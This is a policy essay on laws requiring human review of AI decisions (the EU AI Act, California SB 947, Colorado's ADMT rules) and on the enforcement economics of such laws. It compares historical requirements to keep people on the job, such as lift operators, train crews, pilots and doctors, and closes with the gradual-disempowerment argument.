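As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind anyone. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including these two articles, though older accounts still give August 2026. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

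A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Companies therefore have a reason to install systems before December 2027 and leave the design alone, although AI agents change so often that many would lose the exemption. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Corroborating a dismissal in California

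Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. Under the signed text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If it relies primarily on one, it must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't do so, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the output.

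The Act's weak point is its standard for corroboration, which lets the reviewer rely on the same data the system used. Software might recommend dismissing a warehouse worker because her scanner sat idle for too long. The reviewer could then open the scanner log, see the idle minutes and agree. If the scanner was broken, the reviewer would have confirmed the software's mistake. The Act allows the reviewer to consult personnel files, witnesses and other evidence, but doesn't require it.

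*No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) compares this with Amazon's earlier position. A lawyer for the company wrote in 2018 that its system generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors, and Amazon later said that supervisors could override it. Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at its Baltimore warehouse for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018. If corroborating each dismissal had taken an hour, one person could have done it all in less than two months.

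The Act puts more of the burden of proof on employers. Once the authorities show that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must show that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But workers can't sue under the Act, which only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, though a court can also award punitive damages. A union can waive the Act in a collective agreement that provides its own protection.

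### Proving the review in Colorado

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act covers hiring, lending, housing, health care and insurance. It applies when software "materially influences" a consequential decision about a person. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026) explains that the output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor in it. The law does not exempt companies whose staff review every output, according to BCLP's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026). The industry group CCIA (2026) objected to this low threshold because California's privacy rules apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

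The state adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the main one. If a company reviews software's ranking, score or recommendation before or during a decision, the state presumes that this output materially influenced the result. The company can rebut this with evidence that the reviewer analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so.

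In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on the list without looking at anything else can't rebut it.

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), lists among the relevant questions whether the decision-maker "saw the primary evidence, or only the ADMT output". The insurer's reviewer who reads only the agents' summary of a claim would fall short on this question.

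The adopted list of evidence also lets a company show that it made a decision inconsistent with the software's output, but this item is less helpful. If the agents get 0.5% of claims wrong, even a perfect reviewer would disagree with them only once in 200 claims. A company short of evidence might be tempted to welcome disagreements that make its decisions worse.

A company that fails to rebut the presumption hasn't broken the law, but it must explain the software's role to anyone who receives an adverse decision, let them correct their data, and offer them a human review if they ask. The reviewer must be an individual with authority to approve, modify or override the decision (Duane Morris, *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions*, 2026). Under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" the reviewer, which is the clearest protection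 of human judgement in any of these laws.

However, companies must provide human review only where it is commercially reasonable. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists factors including the cost of the review and the potential harm to the consumer. A company that declines to provide a review must support its decision with specific evidence. An insurer might justify declining with the same cost calculation that led it to dismiss its reviewers, at least for small claims.

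Colorado therefore doesn't require a company to have a person make the initial decision. The company can let software decide, send the notices and employ a small team to review decisions when people ask. Careful human review before a decision frees the company from those duties, but may cost more than complying with them.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the rules become final 20 days after publication. Enforcement could start later, because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged the Act in court. The state can't enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

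### Where the law needs a human being

| Rule | What it secures | Does it need a human being? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention on request, and real influence if the company says a person decided | Yes | 2018 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Power to override | Yes | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 947 | Presence, with a limited check | Yes | July 2027 |
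| Colorado's presumption | Proof of review | Yes, to rebut it | January 2027, enforcement on hold |
| Colorado's review on request | Independent judgement | Yes, without AI's help | January 2027, enforcement on hold |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent audit | Not necessarily | 2028 |

A new Illinois law regulates the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, not those that use AI to decide claims or dismiss staff. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the law will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An audit firm with no ties to the developer could count as independent even if software did most of its testing. Whether people must do the work depends on how the state and the profession define an auditor. Even a strict definition might protect only the jobs of the partners who sign the audits.

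The laws that do require a person mostly don't specify how much work that person must do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that the law should distinguish between people who merely monitor a system, people who act once at the end, and people who work with it throughout. An insurer that can satisfy a rule by having a person act once at the end will rarely pay for more human involvement.

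### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a law required the hypothetical insurer to have a person review every claim. Its agents have improved, so a review that costs $3 saves it only $1.25, and it gains $1.75 by skipping one. If inspectors examine one claim in 1,000, the fine has to make up for the 999 they never see:

fine ≥ (cost − value) / chance of inspection = $1.75 / 0.001 = $1,750

for each unreviewed claim. A $500 penalty, as in SB 947, would be enough only if inspectors examined at least one claim in 286.

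The insurer does better to have a reviewer click "approve" without examining the claim than to skip the review. A five-minute review costs $3, so a five-second click costs 5 cents. If inspectors can see only that a person approved the claim, the click passes as a review, and no fine, however large, will deter the insurer. If they can recognise one empty click in five, the chance of a fine is one in 5,000. The insurer gains $1.70 by clicking, so the fine has to be $8,500 to cancel that gain.

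Better evidence may therefore achieve more than larger fines. Reviewing 10,000 claims a day for five minutes each takes about 104 people working eight-hour shifts, while just clicking through them takes two. An inspector who compares the number of claims with the staff hours would notice a shortage of reviewers without opening a file.

One such inspection would also expose a year of clicks. The insurer saves $17,000 a day by clicking, or $4.25 million over 250 working days. If the chance of an inspection is one in ten each year, the fine has to be at least $42.5 million to offset the savings. The AI Act caps fines for breaches of Article 26 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Under a similar cap, a regulator could fine the insurer that much only if its revenue exceeded about $1.4 billion.

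Companies can fake review hours too, by leaving each file open on the screen for five minutes. A test with planted errors is harder to fake, because a reviewer who misses all 20 plainly isn't reviewing. None of the rules in the table expressly requires companies to run that test.

Successful enforcement isn't always desirable either. In this example the insurer bears the whole loss from its mistakes, so making it carry out a $3 review to prevent $1.25 of harm wastes $1.75. When the insurer bore only 40% of the loss, a $3 review prevented $5 of harm but saved the insurer only $2. In that case a $1,000 fine would be enough to make the insurer carry out the reviews, and each one would produce a net gain of $2. A legislature has to know the error rate and who bears the losses to tell these cases apart, unless it thinks customers are owed a human decision regardless of cost.

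### Penalties in contracts

Customers can also write penalties into their contracts, and Bauer thinks they will have to until the AI Act's oversight rules apply. A provider's promise to pay if its work fails shows that its experts are real only if a court will enforce a sum larger than the customer's loss. Bauer models how large that sum can be.

Bauer starts from English law. Since the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Cavendish v Makdessi*, courts have refused to enforce an agreed payment for breach of contract only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest it protects. Keeping human experts ready to step in might be such an interest. But Bauer argues that the interest exists only if the contracts let customers distinguish between providers, which requires large payments. So what courts will enforce depends on the market, which in turn depends on what courts will enforce.

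Let *m* be the payment people expect courts to enforce, as a multiple of the actual loss. Let *F*(*m*) be the share of contracts in which a payment of that size is enough to distinguish the providers, and *λ* the most that courts will add to simple compensation. Courts then enforce

*D*(*m*) = 1 + *λF*(*m*),

and expectations settle where *m* = *D*(*m*).

Expectations can always settle at 1, which is simple compensation. Customers can't prove every failure, so simple compensation is never large enough to distinguish the providers, *F* is zero, and the courts see no interest to protect. Higher payments can also be stable. Bauer's figures for England imply a *λ* of 3, so courts might enforce up to four times the loss. Suppose people expect a multiple of 2 and this is enough in 60% of contracts. Courts then enforce 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8 times the loss, and expectations rise. If people expect 1.5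 and this is enough in only 10% of contracts, courts enforce 1.3 times the loss, and expectations fall towards 1. The 60% and 10% are invented, but Bauer puts the real tipping point for England at 1.77.

If insurers withdraw cover and providers can afford to promise only 1.5 times the loss, customers can no longer tell providers apart, and the enforceable multiple starts to fall. The multiple recovers if insurers restore cover before it drops below 1.77, but not if they restore it later. Thirty periods after insurers restored cover in one of Bauer's simulations, the multiple was still 1.

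A proof checker has confirmed the core of this argument, but it can't confirm whether judges behave as the model assumes. Bauer also finds that the damage is limited, because the parties can word their contract to avoid the problem, for example by agreeing on a lower price for work that fails instead of a penalty.

Payments of this kind are due when the work fails, so the customer, unlike the regulator, doesn't need to know whether the provider's expert read the file or just clicked on it. Because the payments depend on failure and not on review, a provider whose AI rarely fails has little reason to keep the expert.

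## When legal requirements have kept people in a job

Most laws on human review of AI are too new to show whether they will last. But legislators, regulators and unions have often insisted that a person stay with a machine that could do most of the work, and some of those requirements lasted for decades before ending.

### Lift operators and locomotive firemen

Push-button lifts were running in the 1890s, but fifty years later most large American buildings still had operators, and owners paid at least one wage per shift for each lift. Older lifts took some skill to run, since the operator had to stop the car level with the floor and work the doors, and many passengers distrusted a lift without an operator. Some building codes and licensing rules required an attendant, but union contracts and tenants' expectations probably did more than the law to keep operators in work.

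In September 1945 about 15,000 lift operators and other building staff in New York went on strike, and much of the city's office work stopped for days. Landlords saw how much they depended on the operators, and so had a reason to replace them. In 1950 the manufacturer Otis installed operatorless lifts in a Dallas office tower. Once automatic doors and emergency telephones had dealt with the main safety objections, cities had little reason to require an attendant. The economist James Bessen later found that, of 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, lift operator was the only one that had disappeared largely because of automation.

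Locomotive firemen had a stronger union and more law behind them. They kept up the steam in coal-burning engines, work that diesel engines don't need. But in 1937 their union won a national agreement that put a fireman on larger diesels, and several states had "full crew" laws that set minimum crew sizes. The union argued that firemen kept a lookout, checked the engines and could step in if the engineer fell ill. Railway companies estimated that unnecessary jobs of all kinds cost $500 million a year.

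A presidential commission concluded in 1962 that most freight and yard diesels, which had no fire to tend, could run safely without a fireman. In August 1963, hours before a national strike, Congress ordered arbitration, and the arbitrators let the railways phase out about 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. Voters in California and Washington State repealed crew laws in 1964 and 1966. The Supreme Court upheld Arkansas's crew laws in 1968, because the evidence on safety conflicted and weighing it was the legislature's job. By 1972, after firemen had worked on diesels for 35 years, the union had agreed to phase out the job, except as training for future engineers.

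### The second person on a freight train

American train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit's ruling in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The engineer drives the train, and the conductor manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns.

Pressure for a federal minimum crew size began in July 2013, when a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec and killed 47 people. The engineer had parked the train for the night without setting enough hand brakes. Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second person would have prevented the disaster.

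The US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a rule requiring two-person train crews in 2016 and withdrew it in 2019, reasoning that its accident data did not show one-person crews to be less safe. A rail union challenged the withdrawal, and in 2021 a federal court overturned it, partly because the agency had not addressed safety concerns raised by most commenters. When the FRA tried again, it received about 13,500 comments. More than 98.5% of them supported a rule, which the railways opposed, though people who write to regulators aren't a random sample of the public.

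The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) made two-person train crews the default. Smaller railways may keep one-person operations that had already run for two years, and need only give notice to start new ones that don't carry hazardous cargo. The largest railways need approval for one-person operations, as does any railway that wants to start carrying hazardous cargo with one person. The applicant must submit a risk assessment, and the agency must find the plan "as safe or safer" than a two-person crew. Lone engineers also need an alerter, which replaces part of what the second person did by sounding an alarm if the engineer stops responding and eventually applying the brakes.

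The FRA put the cost of the rule at $6.6 million over ten years. The railways said it had ignored the largest cost, the wages they could no longer save. The court replied that they could still save those wages by applying for approval. The true cost therefore depends on how often the FRA grants it. If the FRA refused a railway that wanted to cut 1,000 conductors, each costing $120,000 a year, that railway would forgo $120 million in savings annually, about 18 times the FRA's ten-year estimate for the whole industry.

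Little of the evidence for the rule is statistical. The FRA cited trains nearly three miles long, research on crews' mental workload, and a rise of more than 40% in the rate of accidents caused by human factors between 2013 and 2022. But most trains already had two people during those years, so the rise is weak evidence about the effect of crew size. The FRA also counted eight safety functions of a conductor that Positive Train Control, the system that automatically prevents collisions and speeding, doesn't perform. One former engineer testified that his conductor had saved a child by running onto the nose of the locomotive to warn her off the track. The derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023 added to the pressure for a rule, although that train had three people aboard.

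On 11 August 2026 the court upheld the rule 2-1. The majority thought that requiring statistical certainty would force the FRA to wait for one-person trains to crash. The dissenting judge found that neither the studies nor the cost estimate justified the rule, according to Reuters' *Les compagnies ferroviaires américaines de fret voient leur recours rejeté*. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argues against the rule on the grounds that one-person crews have run safely and that Congress had declined to set a minimum crew size itself.

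The engineers' union, BLET, gave the Trump administration "full credit" for defending a rule that the Biden administration had written. It now wants Congress to put the rule into statute and require a certified engineer and a certified conductor, because the present rule sets the number of workers without protecting their professions. *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule* (Curley, 2026) reports that the railways asked the full court in September to rehear the case.

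The railways also complained that the approval test is virtually impossible to pass. The court found no support for this, and there is little experience to judge it by. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Petitions for Special Approval of One-Person Train Crew Operations* (2026) invited comments on a request from the First Coast Railroad eleven months after the date on the railway's letter, although under the rule the agency should normally decide within 120 days. One slow petition doesn't prove that approval is impossible, but delay protects conductors' jobs even if every request eventually succeeds.

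The same agency has been more willing to reduce human track inspection. FreightWaves' *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* describes a five-year waiver, announced in December 2025, that lets railways cut back some visual inspections if they put lasers and cameras on ordinary trains. A person must still verify the important findings. The railways' trade association says the technology has reduced some track defects by 90% in some cases, while unions fear that inspectors will lose their jobs. It is easier to count the defects that an inspector and a laser each miss on the same mile of track than the accidents that a conductor prevented.

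### The second airline pilot

Large American airliners used to need a third person in the cockpit, the flight engineer. Pilots' unions fought to keep the post, but in 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could fly the new jets safely. The job disappeared as airlines replaced their fleets. American and European rules still require two pilots on airliners.

Manufacturers have proposed letting one of the two pilots sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as having both pilots at the controls. In September 2024 researchers tested crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich, measuring their workload, awareness and decisions in normal flight and when equipment failed. The study concluded that, with current cockpits, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently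 demonstrated".

The agency had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia (2025) in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, and it paused the research in June 2025. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists what the agency wants first, including systems that manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats. Companies have kept developing AI for cockpits. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that they demonstrated some of it in Cologne in September 2026, while the agency moved towards specific requirements for such systems.

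UBS estimated in 2017 that pilotless aircraft could save the industry more than $35 billion a year. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that commercial pressure must not shape the decision and cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose design flaws contributed to two fatal crashes. The association called the study a "reality check" but warned that the motives for cutting crews remain, according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*. Pilots have an obvious interest in keeping their jobs, but those still flying would also share the risk of a crash.

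Equal safety is very hard to prove when accidents are rare. If *n* flights pass without a fatal accident, we can be 95% confident only that the fatal accident rate is below about 3/*n*. Suppose two-pilot airliners have one fatal accident in 5 million flights. Demonstrating an equally low rate would take about 15 million flights without a fatal accident, and airlines can't make those flights until the regulator allows them. The regulator therefore has to rely on simulators and engineering arguments, which can rarely prove that a risk is absent.

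The US Federal Aviation Administration recently ended exemptions that for 40 years had let one pilot fly some Cessna Citation business jets designed for two. The change affects about 1,250 aircraft, according to Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*. The agency found that training providers had kept incomplete records, that examiners had run improper checks and that some records were false, as National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports. It also estimated that these jets, flown by one pilot, had accidents at about twice the rate of similar models certified for one. The agency acted on that comparison even though it doesn't show that a second pilot would have halved the rate, since the aircraft also differ in design.

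### Doctors who must sign

American law increasingly requires a doctor or other qualified professional to make or review the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment. Since January 2025, California has let only a licensed physician or other qualified professional refuse or reduce care as medically unnecessary, whatever software the insurer uses. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas adopted related limits in 2025, and federal rules require a qualified professional to review such refusals by private Medicare plans. The laws, which doctors and patients both support, let insurers approve treatment automatically, so the cost of review grows with the number of refusals.

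None of these laws lets software earn an exemption by passing a test, as a railway can. Their weakness is enforcement, because a law that requires a doctor's decision has little effect if the doctor spends only a second or so on it. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed the refusals took 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 50,000 hours at ten minutes each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process.

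Utah has started letting a chatbot renew some prescriptions without a doctor. The chatbot, from the company Doctronic, asks patients about their condition and can send a renewal straight to the pharmacy. State and federal law don't technically allow an AI program to renew a prescription, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the service covers 190 common medicines, excludes painkillers and drugs for attention disorders, and costs the patient $4. Doctronic also carries malpractice insurance for the system.

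Doctors must check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system may work alone in that class. In the first five months, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026), the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory test, before deciding on the rest. At those rates, in about 65 of every 1,000 requests, the system working alone would recommend renewal when a doctor would first want more information, though its recommendations in those cases wouldn't necessarily be wrong. Doctors also thought 31% of the cases the AI passed to them didn't need their attention.

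The reviewing doctors, like the insurer's reviewer who sees only the agents' summary, relied on information the AI had gathered, so they may have missed anything it failed to ask about. A sample of 250 is also small for finding rare harm. Even if it contained no dangerous renewals, the true rate could be as high as 12 in every 1,000, by the same arithmetic as for aircraft.

The state's Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after the state had made it. In April, the board asked officials to suspend the trial. They refused, pointing out that doctors were still checking every recommendation. The American Medical Association also objected to leaving doctors out. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law scholar, warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted system without facing the same scrutiny again.

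Radiologists have kept more control. In 2020 the two main American radiology societies told the Food and Drug Administration that it was too early for software to read scans alone. In Europe, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained certification in 2022 for software that reports chest X-rays on its own when it is highly confident that they are normal. A Danish study by Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested another commercial system on X-rays from 1,529 patients. The system missed 10 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, while radiologists' original reports had missed more than a quarter. But it confidently cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, about 8% of all the X-rays, so radiologists would still have had to read most of them even if the system had been allowed to report alone.

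The standard is different where radiologists are scarce. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended that software may replace human readers when screening adults' chest X-rays for tuberculosis. In many of the countries with the most tuberculosis, the X-rays would probably otherwise go unread for weeks.

### What might make a requirement last

Several conditions could explain these outcomes: an organised group that benefits from the rule, a visible disaster, a modest cost of compliance, enforcement that detects compliance in name only, no competitors exempt from the rule, and enough competent people to do the work. The table covers all but the last.

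| Person required | Organised defenders | Disaster behind the rule | Cost per customer or load | Empty compliance easy to detect | Rivals outside the rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift operator | Yes | No | High | Yes | No | Gone |
| Locomotive fireman | Yes | No | Low | Partly | Lorries | Gone |
| Second train crew member | Yes | Yes | Low | Partly | Lorries | In force, under challenge |
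| Second airline pilot | Yes | Yes | Low | Partly | No | In force |
| Doctor refusing care | Yes | No, but a scandal | Moderate | No | Few | Spreading |
| Doctor renewing a prescription | Yes | No | High | No | Other states | Waived in Utah |

All of these jobs had organised defenders, so organisation can't explain why some lasted. Organisation may still be necessary, and it seems to help most when the group has a formal role in the procedure. Rail unions could comment on the crew rule, sue over its withdrawal and join the case that upheld it. Utah's licensing board had no such opportunity before the state signed its agreement.

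Rules introduced after a disaster don't always last. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people aboard. Within days European regulators recommended that two people always be in the cockpit. The next year they let airlines drop the practice if their own risk assessments supported that, and several did. The requirement for two pilots is much older and is based on far more than one crash.

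The cost of a required worker matters most in relation to the price of the service. Suppose a second train crew member costs $60 an hour and the train carries 200 containers, which adds 30 cents an hour to each container. A co-pilot at $200 an hour adds about $1.11 an hour for each of 180 passengers. But if a doctor's time costs $150 an hour and a careful renewal takes four minutes, the review costs $10, more than double Doctronic's fee. Requirements to review many small decisions are therefore the most at risk, and checking AI agents' output often involves this kind of review. Relative cost is not a fully reliable guide, though, since the fireman added little to the cost of a load and still lost his job.

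Rules that require someone to be present are the easiest to enforce. An inspector can count the people in a locomotive without knowing what any of them does. Such rules protect the job much better than the work, because a second crew member who sleeps through the trip still meets the requirement. Checking the quality of someone's work is harder, as Cigna's 1.2 seconds and the false Citation records both suggest. Officials took decades to withdraw the Citation exemptions, although single-pilot flying was never a secret.

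The best argument for relaxing a legal requirement for human work is a shortage of people competent to do it. Utah justifies its trial partly by saying that patients run out of medicine while waiting for a busy doctor, and the World Health Organization's advice on tuberculosis has a similar rationale. If automation leaves juniors with too little practice to become experts, a requirement for expert review will become harder to meet and easier to waive. Regulators could respond by paying for training, as the railways in effect did when they kept firemen's posts for future engineers.

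The cases suggest that who bears the burden of proof may matter more than any of these conditions. In 2019 the FRA had no data showing that one-person crews were dangerous, and it withdrew its rule. In 2024 it still had no such data, but it put the burden on railways that wanted smaller crews, and its rule survived in court. The burden of proof also protects European pilots, because manufacturers must show that smaller crews would be as safe. Software for inspecting track can meet such a burden with ordinary data, and software for renewing prescriptions may eventually do so. A requirement is most likely to last where the harm it prevents is rare and those who want to remove the person must prove that the person is unnecessary.

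These inferences rest on a handful of cases, and surviving rules are easier to find than repealed ones. Unions and regulators still write about the second pilot, but few people remember that Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of a self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag, a rule Parliament dropped for light vehicles in 1896. A list of long-lived rules doesn't show how many others lawmakers quietly repealed, and a list made in 1950 would probably have included the requirement for a locomotive fireman, which later ended. Even similar cases can leave it unclear why one rule survives and another doesn't. Oregon and New Jersey both banned drivers from pumping their own petrol around 1950, but Oregon ended its ban in 2023 and New Jersey kept its own.

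### Competition between firms and places

Firms and governments have reasons to weaken these rules even if nobody disputes their purpose. In *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray reports that Catalini thinks calls to restrict AI to assisting people are unlikely to hold up, given the competitive pressure to deploy it. Catalini would rather see investment in tools that monitor AI's output and bring people back in when needed.

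His prediction is most convincing when a rule binds some competitors and not others. If every insurer in a state must have a doctor sign refusals, an insurer that obeys won't lose business to the others unless they cheat by having doctors sign without properly reviewing the cases. The insurers may still lobby against the rule.

Rail is a case where the crew rule doesn't cover a competitor. The railways submitted a study warning that automated lorries could gain a labour-cost advantage over trains with two-person crews. If a lorry driver costs $30 an hour and pulls one container, removing the driver saves $30 an hour per container, while removing the second train crew member saves 30 cents. The railways' fear is reasonable, but cutting their crews would win back only a hundredth of the lorries' gain. In such a case, competition gives companies a good argument for repeal, even though repeal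 would do little to help them compete.

States and countries also compete for business. Doctronic has discussed its system with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri, and a state that refuses may worry about losing investment or leaving its patients with more expensive care. But Utah's trial requires patients to confirm that they are physically in Utah. A legislature can base a review requirement on where the customer is, as California does for health insurance, so that a company can't avoid it by moving its office abroad. This is harder for goods and services whose buyers can travel, or whose production leaves no trace of who checked it. A European engineering firm that must have a person check every drawing may lose foreign customers to a firm without that requirement, even if Europe enforces its rules well at home.

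The requirement for a second pilot has survived decades of fierce competition between airlines, so competition doesn't make repeal inevitable. Under international agreements, aviation safety rules apply to foreign airlines too, and a crash can ruin the company that caused it. Catalini's prediction looks much stronger where regulators can't reach rival companies and customers can't see the harm.

### If institutions stop needing people's work

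Even a rule that faces no competition needs a government willing to enforce it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that AI could weaken that willingness even if no AI system seeks power and no leader intends harm.

One argument is that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, buying things and going to court. These institutions also depend on people to staff offices, fight wars, pay taxes and produce goods, and people can withhold that help. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that dependence ends. Each company and government then has a reason to replace people because its competitors are doing so, even if they would all prefer to stop.

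Kulveit and colleagues expect the deliberate controls to weaken too. A government that draws its revenue from a few AI companies has more reason to listen to them than to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and have less need to bargain with taxpayers. The AI companies can also use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion. As people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to use their influence in others to recover it. They could eventually become unable to change course, even though no one decided to exclude them.

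On this view, legal requirements for human review would be among the early losses. Officials can weaken them without repealing them, by granting waivers, leaving inspectors' posts empty, or accepting a click as a review. The cases give the argument some support. Congress intervened over the firemen in 1963 because a strike would have stopped the trains, and New York's lift operators mattered because offices couldn't work without them. A union of reviewers whom a company employs only because the law requires it would have much less power to strike, since the machines would keep running unless the law also required them to stop whenever no reviewer was present.

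One reply is that votes don't depend on labour. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in rich democracies are reluctant to cut pensions. The two-person crew rule also came through public comments and court cases, with support from administrations of both parties, rather than through a strike. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners have always lived among a working majority, with children who work and vote, so their security is weak evidence about a country where hardly anyone's work is needed. Many governments also extended the vote partly because they needed mass armies or feared revolt. But a right that arose from need can outlast it. Most of Britain's hereditary peers kept their seats in the House of Lords until 1999, centuries after kings had stopped relying on their ancestors' soldiers.

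Ownership doesn't depend on labour either. Shareholders receive dividends without working, and Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982. Norway is a good counterexample to the comparison with oil states because it has managed enormous oil revenue while remaining a democracy, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its citizens still pay high taxes and do most of the country's work. Company ownership is very unequal, so it would protect most people only if a government first spread it more widely. An owner who receives more when a company employs fewer reviewers also has a reason to vote against requiring them.

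The legal counterargument is that courts protect people whose labour nobody needs. Children can own property, and a company can't void a disabled customer's contract because she doesn't work. Constitutions can also make some rights hard to remove. But courts depend on officials to carry out their rulings, and Utah waived its prescribing rules without repealing the statutes. Legal protections are therefore more likely to survive attempts at open repeal than a gradual loss of interest in enforcing them.

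These replies give good reason to doubt that people would lose all control, but they don't show that anyone would use the control they kept to preserve jobs in oversight. Voters who live comfortably on dividends or benefits might see little point in paying reviewers. Their interest in oversight as customers is more durable. A passenger has the same reason to want a second pilot whether or not pilots can strike, and a patient refused treatment may want a doctor to look at her case whether or not anyone needs her own work. If the dependence on labour does fade, requirements that protect the public's safety or standing have a better chance of surviving than those that mainly protect a workforce, provided the public still believes that having a person in the role makes a difference.
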